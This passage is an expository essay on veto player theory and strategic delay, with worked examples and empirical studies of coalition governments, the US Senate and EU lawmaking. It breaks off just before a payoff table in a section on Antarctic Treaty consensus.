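# Veto players, strategic delay and the persistence of the status quo

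## Defaults, vetoes and delay: what the words mean

Parliaments, treaty conferences, company boards and households often leave a rule in place for years although many of the people involved want a different one. Veto player theory and the war of attrition both help explain why. Veto player theory, from political science, deals with decisions that need the consent of several parties, any one of which can block change. The war of attrition, a model that economists took from biology, deals with contests in which waiting hurts both sides, but each hopes the other will give in.

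Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena share a house. Their only rule about noise is that music goes off at 10 pm, and they have agreed to change it only if all three say yes.

### Who can stop a change

The rule in force when a decision comes up is the *status quo*, here 10 pm. Each of the three also has a favourite time, which political scientists call an *ideal point*: 10.30 for Lena, 11 for Ruth and midnight for Omar. Suppose they judge every other time only by its distance from their favourite. Lena then likes 11 as much as 10, since both are half an hour off, and she prefers anything in between to the status quo. Ruth would be happier with any time between 10 and midnight, and Omar with any time between 10 and 2 am. So all three prefer any time between 10 and 11 to the status quo.

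A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. People who oppose a change but cannot block it are not veto players. The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the idea in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). Constitutions create some veto players, such as the House, the Senate and the President in the United States, and politics creates others, such as the parties in a coalition government.

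The neighbour may still get his way if he knows where to intervene. Suppose a proposal in this house has to go on a list on the fridge, survive the Sunday meeting and then collect three signatures. Each stage is a *veto point*, a place in the procedure where a proposal can stop. The neighbour can talk to Lena before the Sunday meeting, for example. Immergut (2010) points out in *Political Institutions* that opponents use veto points to block a proposal, and that the points do not veto anything by themselves.

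In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990), Ellen Immergut had already worked this out by comparing doctors' influence on health policy in Sweden, France and Switzerland. Medical associations in all three countries disliked national health insurance and the fee controls that came with it. Swedish doctors looked the strongest, with few competitors and over 90% of them in one association, but they lost the most. In 1969 the government put all hospital doctors on salary. The Swedish cabinet had a secure majority in parliament, so nobody at a later stage could overturn its decisions. French governments of the Fourth Republic had no such majority, and doctors won concessions from members of parliament. Swiss opponents could force a referendum, and by 1970 Switzerland still had no national health insurance.

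Immergut regards veto points as much the same thing as Tsebelis's institutional veto players. Jochem (2003) disagrees in *Veto Players or Veto Points?* He argues that Tsebelis deduces who will object from the parties' positions, whereas Immergut's approach requires the researcher to find out what the opponents actually did. The difference matters most for people like the neighbour, who have influence but no vote.

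A veto holder can only refuse a proposal, while the *agenda setter* has the large advantage of choosing which proposal the others must accept or reject. If Omar makes the offer, he will propose a time just before 11, the latest Lena will accept. If Lena makes the offer, she will propose 10.30 and Omar will accept. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis traces the contrast back to Livy, who described Roman tribunes wearing out their power because they could forbid things but not govern.

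### How many have to agree

All this depends on the *decision rule*, the house's requirement that everyone agree. Under simple majority, two votes carry a change, so any of the three can be outvoted and none is a veto player. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, treats a group that decides this way as one collective veto player. But if Ruth and Omar promise always to vote together, each becomes a veto player again, because no majority can form without both of them.

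A supermajority rule requires some fixed share above half. The US Senate, for example, needs 60 of its 100 members to end a filibuster, which means prolonging debate so that a bill never comes to a vote. Unanimity requires everyone to say yes. A consensus rule requires only that nobody object, so silence counts as consent. Unanimity and consensus can produce different results when someone is absent. If Lena is away for the weekend and the other two housemates agree to a proposal, it fails under unanimity because she hasn't said yes, but passes under consensus because she hasn't objected.

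Absences can make a voting rule stricter. For some amendments the European Parliament needs an absolute majority, meaning half of all its members rather than half of those present. If a share *a* of the members stay away or abstain, supporters need (1/2)/(1 − *a*) of the votes cast. Tsebelis calculates that they need two thirds of the votes cast when a quarter of members are missing, three quarters when a third are missing, and all of them when half are missing.

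Changing the decision rule can remove vetoes without removing any of the people who hold them. In the Council of Ministers, the governments of the European Union's member states decide on laws. An informal agreement had long made unanimity the norm there, so every government was a veto player. In 1987 the Single European Act brought in qualified majority voting, a form of supermajority. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. Tsebelis credits the new rule, but the governments that adopted it also wanted a single market, which probably explains some of the speed.

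### The status quo and the default

The *default*, or reversion point, is what happens if Ruth, Omar and Lena reach no agreement. In the house so far, that is 10 pm again, so the default is the same as the status quo.

Suppose the three had written their 10 pm rule to expire on 31 December. If they decide nothing by then, the house has no rule and Omar can play until three in the morning. Or suppose they agreed last spring that music would stop at 9 pm from 1 January. In both cases 10 pm is the status quo in December, but nobody can keep it by doing nothing. Anyone who wants it to last needs the other two to sign.

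Much of the theory treats the status quo and the default outcome as the same thing. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) uses one symbol for the "status quo or reversion policy". Tsebelis concedes in a footnote to his 2002 book that "default outcome" would be the more accurate term, but he keeps "status quo" because the two are usually the same. He cites Herbert Doering's study of 541 bills in eighteen Western European countries, in which 73% went to a final vote against the status quo. For the rest, he argues that a majority that expects a bad outcome can abort the whole procedure. This works when no change is scheduled, but if existing law sets a date for a change, aborting the vote lets that change take effect.

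The American minimum wage shows that inaction by Congress can either let a policy change or keep it in place. In 1977 Congress legislated a series of increases over four years, from $2.30 an hour to $3.35. *Revolving Gridlock*, a study of Congress from Carter to Clinton, recounts that President Carter later asked to postpone the January 1980 increase because he feared its effects on inflation and jobs. Congress did not act, and the wage went up. The schedule ended with the 1981 increase. Congress again did not act, and the wage stayed at $3.35 while inflation reduced what it could buy. Political scientists call this *policy drift*, in which a rule stays the same but changing conditions alter its effects.

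The EU's AI Act contains duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, that were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the status quo was that companies did not yet have to comply, and the default was that they soon would. Postponement needed the consent of both the Parliament and the Council, followed by publication. The European Parliament, in *AI Act* (2026), announced its approval on 16 June, and EUbusiness, in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), reported the Council's on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old start date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For many of the systems the duties now begin on 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.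 Had either body failed to finish in time, the duties would have started on schedule without their supporters having to win a vote.

Sometimes the default depends on the calendar. If an American president neither signs nor returns a bill within the ten days the Constitution allows, the bill becomes law, provided Congress is still in session. If Congress has adjourned, the bill dies, which *Veto Power* describes as a "pocket veto".

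### When nobody decides, who is free to act?

When a group decides nothing, the result can be a permission or a prohibition, depending on the default. Suppose Omar wants a dog and Lena objects. If everything the three members of the household have not jointly forbidden is allowed, the dog moves in, and Lena would need Omar's consent to get rid of it. If everything they have not jointly allowed is forbidden, her objection keeps the dog out. The people and their voting rule are the same in both cases.

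The amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, effective from 2 December 2026, as AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. This changed the default under the Act. Before the amendment, such systems would have stayed off the Act's list of prohibitions if the Parliament and the Council disagreed, whereas now the ban stays in place if they disagree.

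A veto therefore protects the default, whether good or bad. Tsebelis declines to say whether that is desirable in general. People who dislike the present rules want a system that can act quickly, while people who like them want one that cannot. His example of a status quo worth protecting is established civil rights, and his example of one that was not is minority rule in South Africa.

### Defeat, gridlock and delay

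When the rule is unchanged and music still goes off at 10, a passer-by cannot tell whether the three voted down a proposal, had no proposal that could succeed, or have put off a change that would suit them all.

Suppose that Omar proposes midnight and Lena refuses. This is a *defeat*, and it rules out only midnight, since a proposal of 10.45 would have passed. Tsebelis interprets President Clinton's health care plan this way. The ambitious plan failed, and smaller changes passed afterwards.

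The number of defeated proposals is a poor measure of how much power a veto confers. In the simplest model that Cameron and McCarty review, everyone knows what everyone else wants, so no one makes a doomed proposal and no veto occurs. The veto still affects the outcome, because the proposer moderates the offer to get it accepted. A defeat suggests that the proposer misjudged someone or wanted the proposal to be refused. In September 1988, for example, Democratic leaders in the Senate called up a bill to raise the minimum wage by $1.20, quite sure that a filibuster or a veto by President Reagan would kill it. George Bush, then running for president, had supported an increase, and a veto by his own side would have embarrassed him.

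*Gridlock* is a situation in which no proposal to change the status quo can pass. If Lena takes a job with early shifts and her favourite hour becomes 9, she will refuse anything later than 10. The other two refuse anything earlier, so no redrafting can produce a change that all three accept. *Revolving Gridlock* gives a similar example, in which the twenty senators in the middle of the range want a minimum wage somewhere between $4 and $5, and the wage stands at $4.25. At least 41 senators want $4 or less and can filibuster a rise, while at least 41 want $5 or more and can filibuster a cut, so the wage stays at $4.25 even if a majority would like it higher.

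LegBranch's *The Senate is gridlocked but not for the reason you might think* disputes that the Senate gets stuck in this sense. It argues that a filibuster is not a veto, since senators can talk only for so long and a majority prepared to wait them out would eventually get its vote. If so, a good part of what people call gridlock in the Senate is change that could pass, but only with more time and effort than the majority is willing to spend. The 1988 bill does not settle the question. Fifty-three senators voted to end the debate, seven too few, and the leadership later dropped the bill for the year without finding out how long the minority could have kept talking.

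*Delay* requires a change that could pass. Suppose Lena is back in her old job and again prefers 10.30. All three would welcome 10.45, but the neighbour downstairs will make trouble unless somebody buys a thick carpet for £300. Each of them would rather buy the carpet than live with 10 pm for good, but would much prefer that one of the others bought it. Weeks go by as each waits for another to buy it.

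The economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, studied countries that ran large deficits and high inflation long after it was clear that the policy could not last. The parties agreed that taxes had to rise or spending had to fall, but fought over who would bear the burden. The eventual settlement often resembled one that had failed before. Raymond Poincaré's successful 1926 programme in France was quite similar to his 1924 programme, and much of Israel's July 1985 programme consisted of measures the government had earlier rejected.

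Delay is one natural explanation when people accept terms they once refused. Alesina and Drazen also note that the French settlement of 1924 coincided with a clear consolidation of power by the right. The left may have grown tired of waiting, but it may instead have lost the ability to refuse. In that case, 1924 looks more like gridlock that ended after the list of veto players changed.

### Two theories for two questions

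Veto player theory explains which changes are possible. Its central concept is the *winset*, the set of policies that every required player prefers to the status quo. For the three housemates with their original favourites, the winset is every time between 10 and 11. Tsebelis argues that significant change becomes impossible when veto players are many, far apart in their views and internally united, which he calls *policy stability*. The related *core* is the set of policies that no permitted coalition can replace once they are in force. The theory explains little about when change happens. Jochem stresses that Tsebelis assumes veto players bargain without transaction costs. Players in the model therefore have no reason to settle this month rather than next year.

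The war of attrition is a model of when a change happens, given that it is possible. In the original biological version, two animals fight over a prize. Fighting hurts both, and the one that drops out leaves the prize to the other. Alesina and Drazen replace the animals with social groups and the prize with the lighter share of a tax burden. Each group knows how much it loses by waiting but can only guess how much the other loses. It holds out as long as the chance that its rival is about to give in, multiplied by what it would gain from that, exceeds what it would lose by waiting a little longer. Each group learns about its rival as time passes. Early on, Ruth can hope that Omar is the sort who will buy the carpet within a week, but after two months without a carpet she knows that he isn't.

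## Why each added veto player narrows the possible changes

In the shared house, the music rule could not move past 11 pm because Lena would accept nothing later. Tsebelis built a general theory on this kind of reasoning to compare political systems that are usually classified separately. He groups the United States with Italy because in both countries several bodies or parties must agree before a law changes, whereas in Britain one party usually governs alone. Textbooks group the United States with Britain because both have two main parties, or Britain with Italy because both are parliamentary.

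He starts from the same assumptions as in the house. Players judge a policy only by its distance from their ideal point, in either direction, and a policy changes only if every veto player prefers the new one.

Real politicians' preferences are less symmetrical. A finance minister, for example, may mind overspending more than underspending by the same amount. *Decision Making in Political Systems* acknowledges this but treats it as complicating the diagrams without changing the logic. The omission of side deals is more serious. A party might accept a worse policy on one question in return for a promise on another. Tsebelis accepts that such deals happen but leaves them out because, with enough promises, almost any outcome becomes acceptable to everyone and the theory would rule nothing out.

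### Working out the winset

Suppose three parties govern together and must all agree on the charge for a plastic bag. Their ideal points are 3p, 5p and 8p, and the charge today is 1p. Today's charge is 2p from the first party's ideal, so that party prefers anything between 1p and 5p, and would be no better or worse off at exactly 5p. In general, a player with ideal point *i* prefers everything between *q* and 2*i* − *q* to the status quo *q*, where 2*i* − *q* is the point equally far from *i* on the other side.

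| Party's ideal point | Prefers to a charge of 1p | Prefers to a charge of 4p |
|---|---|---|
| 3p | between 1p and 5p | between 2p and 4p |
| 5p | between 1p and 9p | between 4p and 6p |
| 8p | between 1p and 15p | between 4p and 12p |
| All three | between 1p and 5p | nothing |

The winset is the overlap of the three ranges. From 1p, the charge can rise to anything below 5p. The party that wants 3p sets this limit, and the other two would accept a larger rise. From 4p, the charge cannot move, because that party will accept only a cut and the other two only a rise.

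The same goes for every charge from 3p to 8p. The party that wants 3p refuses any increase, and the party that wants 8p refuses any cut. These charges make up the core. When everyone must agree, the core on a line runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest.

A charge outside the core can move by just under twice its distance from the core's nearer end. A charge of 2p can rise by almost 2p and a charge of 1p by almost 4p, while a charge of 10p can fall to just above 6p. The further a policy is from what everybody wants, the further it can therefore move. Where the new charge ends up depends largely on who makes the proposal. If it ends up at 3p or more, it is inside the core and stays there, even if the party that wants 8p regrets not having held out for 4.9p.

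### When an extra player makes no difference

If a second chamber that wants 2p also has a veto, the winset shrinks from 1p–5p to 1p–3p. Its preferred charge is only 1p above the present charge of 1p, so the chamber refuses anything from 3p upwards. The core also grows and now starts at 2p. The three parties alone could have raised a charge of 2.5p, but with the second chamber's veto that charge could not change.

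If the chamber wanted 6p instead, its veto would not rule out any more charges. It would accept any charge up to 11p, and the party that wants 3p has already ruled out everything from 5p up. Tsebelis calls this the *absorption rule*, which says that a veto player whose ideal point lies among those of the other veto players has no effect on what can pass. In 1995 he applied the rule only to players with identical positions, such as two chambers with the same party majorities, but he later extended it to any position in between.

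Under this rule, the party that wants 5p was redundant from the start. Removing its veto would not change the winset or the core.

An added veto player can therefore narrow the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot widen it, because anything that four players all prefer to the status quo is also preferred by any three of them. The number of players matters less than their positions. Twenty parties spread from 3p to 5p have a core only 2p wide, while two parties at 3p and 8p have one 5p wide. Tsebelis lists distance as a separate cause of policy stability, and calls players with similar positions *congruent*. But greater distance does not always narrow the winset. If the party at 8p moves to 12p, the core stretches to 12p, but a charge of 1p can still rise to just under 5p.

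Changes of government have the same uneven effect. If the charge is 4p and the party that wants 5p decides it wants 7p instead, the charge stays where it is. But if the party that wants 3p leaves the government and one that wants 6p replaces it, the charge can rise to almost 6p. *Decision Making in Political Systems* gives a French example. The Socialists and Communists governed together from 1981 but could not agree on an austerity programme, and the Socialists could adopt one only after the Communists left in 1984.

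Giving a player the power to change policy alone widens the range of possible changes. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga (2009), in *Veto Players in Presidential Regimes*, distinguish veto players, whose consent is necessary but not sufficient, from *decisive players*, whose consent is sufficient. A president who can change the law by decree is decisive. If the party that wants 8p could set the bag charge by decree, a charge of 4p could rise to anything below 12p without the others' consent. Under their definition, the winset contains everything that any decisive player prefers to the status quo, plus everything that all the veto players prefer to it.

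### Two issues at once

Bargaining often covers more than one question. Suppose a government spends £10 billion on defence and £10 billion on social security, and two players must agree to any change. Ana wants to spend £13 billion on defence and £10 billion on social security. Ben wants to spend £10 billion on defence and £13 billion on social security.

Each player's ideal is a point on a graph with defence spending along the bottom and social security spending up the side. Everything Ana prefers to the status quo lies inside a circle centred on her ideal point that passes through the status quo. Ben has a circle too, and the winset is the lens-shaped area where the two overlap. It stretches from the point where both budgets are 10 to the point where both are 13, and covers about 18% of each circle. A third veto player would add a third circle, so the overlap would shrink or stay the same.

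Ana would refuse to raise social security alone, and Ben would refuse to raise only defence. Both prefer 11.5 on each budget to 10 on each, so they can trade. The trade works only if they must accept or reject the package as a whole. Some presidents have an *item veto*, which lets them strike out parts of a bill and sign the rest. If Ana had one, she would keep the extra defence money and cancel the extra social security money. Ben would expect this and refuse the trade, and both budgets would stay at 10. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga argue that an item veto makes policy more stable for this reason.

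With three veto players, the core is the triangle with their ideal points at its corners. Any move from a point inside the triangle takes the policy further from at least one corner, and the player there refuses. The absorption rule carries over, so a fourth player inside the triangle rules out no further changes. To prove this, Tsebelis supposes that all three corner players prefer some policy X to the status quo. Everyone who prefers X is on X's side of the perpendicular bisector of the line between X and the status quo. All three corners are therefore on that side, and so is the whole triangle, including the fourth player.

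*Decision Making in Political Systems* points out that if the same three players decide by majority, some pair can always agree to change the status quo, unless the three ideal points lie on a single straight line. If the third player must also agree, a policy inside the triangle formed by those points cannot be overturned.

Tsebelis measures policy stability by the size of the winset. Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller had already analysed the American constitution by calculating its core, but when groups vote by majority on several issues, there is usually no core, while the winset still exists. If the winset is small, large changes are impossible. If passing a law takes effort, the players may not bother with the small changes that remain.

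### Who counts

Tsebelis distinguishes *institutional* veto players, which a constitution creates, from *partisan* ones, which are the parties in a governing coalition. To count a country's veto players, he starts with the bodies whose consent the constitution requires. Where a stable majority controls one of these bodies, he replaces the body with the majority's parties. Then he drops any player that could block only changes the others would already block. For much of the post-war period, this method gave Germany two veto players, the two governing parties, when they also controlled the upper house, and three when the opposition controlled it.

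An institution counts as a veto player only if it has a formal veto. The House of Lords is not a veto player because it can delay a British bill but cannot stop it for good. The French president is one for government ordinances, which need his signature, but not for laws passed by parliament. When the right won a parliamentary majority under the Socialist President Mitterrand, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then brought the same measures to parliament as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. A president from the majority's own side could also have refused to sign the ordinances, but under the absorption rule he would not have counted as a separate veto player.

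Coalition parties are harder to count, because no constitution requires their consent. In the 1980s five parties governed Italy together, although two of them, the Christian Democrats and the Socialists, had enough seats between them to pass laws without the other three. *Decision Making in Political Systems* counts all five, because a party whose wishes the others ignore can resign and force them to form a new government. Tsebelis later accepted that a party may dislike a bill without wanting to cause a crisis over it, in which case it is not a veto player on that bill. This concession weakens the theory somewhat, because a researcher must now judge how strongly each party objects to each bill, which is close to the case-by-case knowledge that Jochem thought Tsebelis could do without.

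A bill can fail even when every coalition party consents to it. Italian members of parliament used to vote in secret, which let some of them defeat their own government's bills. The government introduced open votes in 1988 to stop this.

### Groups that decide by majority

So far each veto player has had one ideal point, but a parliament has hundreds of members who disagree. On a single issue, this disagreement matters little. *Veto Games* (Miller, 2000) relies on the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. If the members stand in order from left to right and each prefers the nearer of two proposals, the one the middle member prefers wins the vote. One can therefore treat the whole chamber as if it were that member.

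Coalitions change this, just as Ruth and Omar's promise to vote together would in the house. Suppose five parties have equal numbers of seats and want bag charges of 2p, 4p, 6p, 8p and 10p, and the charge is 5p. If any three can form a majority, the parties at 6p, 8p and 10p can raise it to anything below 7p. But if, with the same seats, the parties at 2p, 4p and 6p have agreed to vote only together, the charge can't change, because 5p lies between the lowest and highest of their ideal points.

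With two or more issues there is usually no middle member, and a majority can do things that no sensible individual would. Suppose a committee of three sets the defence and social security budgets. The first member wants 10 for defence and 10 for social security, the second wants 14 and 10, and the third wants 10 and 13. The status quo is 11 and 14. The first two members think 14 is far too much for social security, and both prefer 11 and 6.1, which cuts it by more than half. A single person with a compromise position of 11 and 11 would never accept that cut, because 6.1 is further from 11 than 14 is.

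Social choice theorists use a circle called the *yolk* to describe how far a group can stray in this way. Some lines have a majority of the members on them or to one side, and also a majority on them or to the other side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every such line. For the committee of three, its centre is at 11 and 11 and its radius is 1. If the status quo is a distance *d* from the centre and the yolk has radius *r*, no majority can move policy further than *d* + 2*r* from the centre. Here the status quo is 3 from the centre, so the limit is 5, and the proposal to cut social security to 6.1 comes very close to that limit.

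The third cause of policy stability in Tsebelis's theory, after the number of veto players and the distance between them, is their internal *cohesion*. A collective veto player with a small yolk behaves almost like an individual. One with a large yolk contains different majorities that will accept different things, so its disunity makes a deal with the other veto players easier. The size of the yolk sets only an outer limit on change, however, and a larger yolk doesn't ensure that any proposal can pass. The yolk also tends to shrink as the number of members grows, so cohesion probably matters less for a chamber of 435 than for a small committee.

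Parties have some control over how many coalition deals are possible. If each party agrees on its position before talks begin, the leaders negotiate from fixed positions and fewer deals are possible. More are possible if the leaders reach a deal first and then put it to their members. *Decision Making in Political Systems* suggests that leaders will prefer to make the deal first if they are closer to the other parties than their own members are, and will want a party vote beforehand, to limit what they can concede, if they are more extreme than their members.

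Immergut's veto points are a related explanation of why some governments cannot pass their plans. The same article presents her study of health policy as support for the veto player theory. It identifies one veto player in Sweden and the French Fifth Republic, where reform succeeded, and several in Switzerland and the French Fourth Republic, where it failed.

The French Fourth Republic does not fit Tsebelis's theory well. Majorities there kept shifting, and by Tsebelis's logic a parliament in which any majority can form should be easier to move than one with a fixed coalition. Tsebelis later notes that governments of the period often announced that they would not count Communist votes, which may help explain the mismatch. If one of six equal parties is excluded, a bill needs the votes of four parties out of five instead of four out of six. Immergut's explanation, that the government had no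 secure majority, is more direct.

### Sixty votes in the Senate

Refusing to count Communist votes turned a simple majority requirement into something like a supermajority requirement. The American Senate has a formal one: ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Krehbiel built a theory of Congress around supermajority rules. He argues that a bill's fate depends on the vote that lets its supporters end a filibuster or override a president's veto, rather than the vote that gives it a bare majority. He calls the people who cast these deciding votes *pivots*.

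Suppose the 100 senators stand in a row from left to right, numbered 1 to 100, and ignore the president for the moment. A small move to the right wins the votes of everyone to the right of the status quo. To find 60 of them, the status quo has to be to the left of senator 41, since senators 41 to 100 number exactly 60. A move to the left needs senators 1 to 60, so the status quo has to be to the right of senator 60. Anywhere from senator 41 to senator 60, both moves fail. This range is the *gridlock interval*, and it is the core under a 60-vote rule. (Tsebelis writes that 40 senators can block a bill, but 40 opponents leave 60 supporters, which is just enough to pass it. It takes 41.)

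Adding a president with the same ideal point as senator 80 widens the gridlock interval from 41–60 to 41–67. The president can veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes, or 67 senators. If the status quo is between senators 60 and 67, a move to the left has the 60 votes needed to survive a filibuster. But the president prefers policy further right and vetoes it, and fewer than 67 senators will vote to override. If the status quo is to the right of senator 67, enough senators support a move to the left to override the veto. The left end of the interval stays at 41 because the president will sign a move to the right when the status quo is to the left of senator 41.

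| President's position | Status quos that cannot move |
|---|---|
| None, or at senator 50 | 41 to 60 |
| At senator 63 | 41 to 63 |
| At senator 80 or 95 | 41 to 67 |
| At senator 20 | 34 to 60 |

By the absorption rule, a president at senator 50 blocks no additional changes. A president at 95 blocks no more than one at 80, because the Senate can override a veto by any president beyond senator 67. These figures leave out the House of Representatives, which would also have to pass the bill and would need a two-thirds vote to override a veto.

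Krehbiel argues that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both the White House and Congress, because senators 41 to 60 can block changes whoever is president. He also argues that the bills that do pass usually have large bipartisan majorities. This account differs from the common complaint that blames gridlock on divided government, in which one party holds the White House and the other Congress.

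A new president can still make some policy changes possible. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Krehbiel's book use family leave as an example. The status quo was between the middle member and the veto override pivot on the right. The president was further right and would veto any bill. The 1992 election replaced George Bush with Bill Clinton, and Tsebelis's 1995 article lists family leave among the areas where the new administration could move quickly. This is what Krehbiel's model predicts for a status quo between senators 60 and 67.

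To override a veto, supporters need a bill that suits the senator who supplies the sixty-seventh vote, which often means proposing a smaller change. According to *Revolving Gridlock*, if Bush had opposed a minimum wage increase, Democrats could have watered down their bill until they had the votes to override him.

The senators' numbers show their order but not how far apart they are. If senators 41 and 67 want almost the same thing, only a narrow band of policies is stuck, and the band widens as their preferences diverge. A divided chamber therefore leaves less room for change under a supermajority rule, because the two pivots move apart, whereas under simple majority it leaves more. Tsebelis makes the same point about supermajorities in general.

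### What can change and what does

The winset contains the changes that could pass, but none of them is certain to. *Decision Making in Political Systems* borrows a remark from the political scientist V. O. Key that the potential for change does not guarantee change, but that no change can happen without it.

Veto player theory is better at explaining why policy stays the same than why it changes. Many veto players with distant ideal points are enough to keep a policy roughly where it is. A single veto player can move policy anywhere but has no reason to if it already has what it wants, so its laws alone might look like those of a deadlocked coalition. The Socialists in Sweden and Norway governed alone for long periods, and Tsebelis suspects they may not have wanted to change policies they had made themselves.

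Veto players can also fail to make a change they would all prefer. Miller works through the case of a Congress that does not think ahead. If the status quo is at 1, the president at 3 and the middle member of Congress at 8, the president would sign any bill between 1 and 5. Congress passes its favourite bill, at 8, and the president vetoes it. If Congress cannot override the veto, policy stays at 1, although both would have preferred 4. A Congress that anticipated the veto would have passed a bill just under 5. Tsebelis's winset is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

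Sometimes an event outside the bargaining makes a change possible. Suppose the bag charge is 4p, in the middle of the core, and prices double. The charge now has the effect that 2p used to have, which is outside the core, so all three parties will agree to raise it. They cannot quite restore its old value, because the party that wanted 3p was no happier with 4p than it is with the equivalent of 2p. Policy drift has allowed a change that negotiation alone could not have produced, but the model cannot predict when prices will rise.

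Tsebelis's veto player framework also leaves out impatience. In their book *Bicameralism*, he and Jeannette Money found cases in which the House of Lords killed bills by delaying them until an election, after which the government dropped them. A government in a hurry may make concessions to the Lords to avoid this. Tsebelis acknowledges that the framework cannot account for such cases.

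## Whether more veto players mean less change: evidence and objections

According to veto player theory, governments whose parties are far apart should pass fewer significant laws than governments whose parties agree. Tsebelis (1999) tested this in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, using laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. He placed the parties on a left–right scale and measured the distance between the two furthest apart in each government, since the parties between them make no difference on a single scale. Governments with a greater distance between these two parties did pass fewer significant laws.

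The effect was small and rather fragile. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, puts it at about one fewer labour law for the most divided government than for a one-party government. He also points out that the relationship is no longer statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four lasted unusually long, which gave them more time to pass laws.

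Tsebelis had only 75 laws to work with. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, used more than 1,000 country reports written for investors and governments to record about 5,600 reforms of welfare, tax, labour and economic policy in 13 countries over some twenty years from the mid-1980s. Each country averaged just under 18 reforms a year. Across all governments together, the distance between the governing parties made no detectable difference.

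In *minimal winning cabinets*, where the government would lose its majority if any party left, going from a very united government to a very divided one did lower the predicted number of reforms, by 5.6 a year, or about 32%. Angelova and colleagues found no such effect in minority governments, which need votes from outside, or in oversized coalitions, which have at least one party to spare. Tsebelis's 1999 data show the same pattern. We would expect this if vetoes matter, because a minimal winning cabinet is the only one of the three in which the governing parties are exactly the parties whose consent a law needs. But Tsebelis counts every governing party as a veto player in all three kinds of government, and minimal winning cabinets account for only about half the years in the sample.

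Governments also introduced about a quarter more reforms in recession years, and more when their views differed sharply from those of their predecessors. Both conditions affect how much anyone wants change, whereas distance between the parties affects how hard it is to achieve. The number of reforms is also only a rough indicator of change. The theory is about how far policy can move, but Angelova and colleagues counted each measure in a package separately, so ten modest adjustments score higher than one sweeping law.

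Constitutions provide another test, since they differ widely in how many bodies must agree to an amendment. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton compared 790 past and present constitutions and found that the formal rules had no measurable effect on how often countries amended them. They suggested that some countries have a culture of amending. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) left out undemocratic countries, whose rulers can ignore the constitution, and scored how strict the amendment rules were in 94 democracies. These countries averaged 0.28 amendments a year, or about one every four years. A constitution one standard deviation stricter than average had about 0.06 fewer amendments a year.

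Tsebelis also predicted that amendment rates would vary more among countries with flexible constitutions, because easy rules allow amendments without giving anyone a reason to make them. The rates do vary more, especially for amendments that experts on each country rated as fundamental. This is partly arithmetic, since countries that almost never amend their constitutions cannot differ much in how often they do it. For fundamental amendments alone, the evidence that strict rules lower the average rate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

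### Voting rules and the speed of European law

The European Community's move to qualified majority voting in 1987 looks like another good test, and Tsebelis credits it with the rapid completion of the single market. Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) disputes the usual history. Golub collected 1,262 proposals made between 1974 and 1995 for directives, which are laws that member states must write into their own legislation. The median time from proposal to adoption fell from 1,177 days to 236 between 1974 and 1978, when every government supposedly had a veto. He concludes that the reforms of 1987 and 1992 slowed lawmaking.

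The faster decisions of the 1970s might still fit the theory. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, describe how governments at a 1974 summit in Paris informally agreed to renounce an earlier informal agreement that had protected national vetoes. If governments kept to the 1974 agreement, some of those vetoes had already gone.

The later reforms let a majority of governments outvote the rest, but they also gave the European Parliament a second reading of many proposals in 1987 and the power to reject some of them outright in 1992. Koenig and Schulz (1997) found that majority voting shortened the time between proposal and decision and that the Parliament's involvement lengthened it. Schulz and Koenig (2000) used the same interval as their main measure of the EU's efficiency. Golub objected that unpublished 1996 work by the same pair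 covered only proposals made after 1984 and so could not compare lawmaking before and after the reforms.

Golub later came closer to their view. In *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, he judged four earlier studies unreliable and fitted a new statistical model to his own data. For the most important types of legislation, majority voting sped decisions up, while the Parliament's new powers and extreme differences between governments slowed them down. König (2007), who analysed every Commission proposal from 1984 to 1999, also found that majority voting sped decisions up and that the Parliament slowed them modestly. Lawmaking was still slowing significantly overall, so the voting rule was not the only influence on its speed.

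Golub found that decisions became faster as more countries joined, which is awkward for veto player theory. More members should make agreement harder if anything, and Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, calculated by how much. With 15 members, 2,549 of the 32,768 combinations of governments had enough votes to pass a law, or 7.8%. With 25 members and a similar threshold, the share was 3.6%. A draft constitution would have raised it to 22.5%, and the compromise governments agreed in 2004 brought it to about 10%. As Tsebelis acknowledges, these figures don't account for what the governments want. If all 25 want the same law, they will pass it under any of these rules.

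Häge (2012) raises a more basic objection, that the spatial theory of voting does not explicitly predict how long a decision takes. A directive that passes after three years may have been acceptable to everyone from the start. The studies of decision speed show that vetoes and delay often occur together in the EU, but they do not test the theory directly.

### Consensus in the Antarctic

Some organisations decide by consensus and so keep no record of votes. van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, modelled such a body and then examined the records of the Antarctic Treaty, under which governments have managed the continent for more than sixty years. In the model, each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, and the proposal passes if nobody vetoes it.

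In the main illustration, a member loses 0.5 by taking a public position and a further 0.25 by vetoing. Every member gains 0.5 when any decision passes. A member's response then depends on how much it likes the proposal, with negative numbers meaning dislike. The payoffs below are relative to standing aside.

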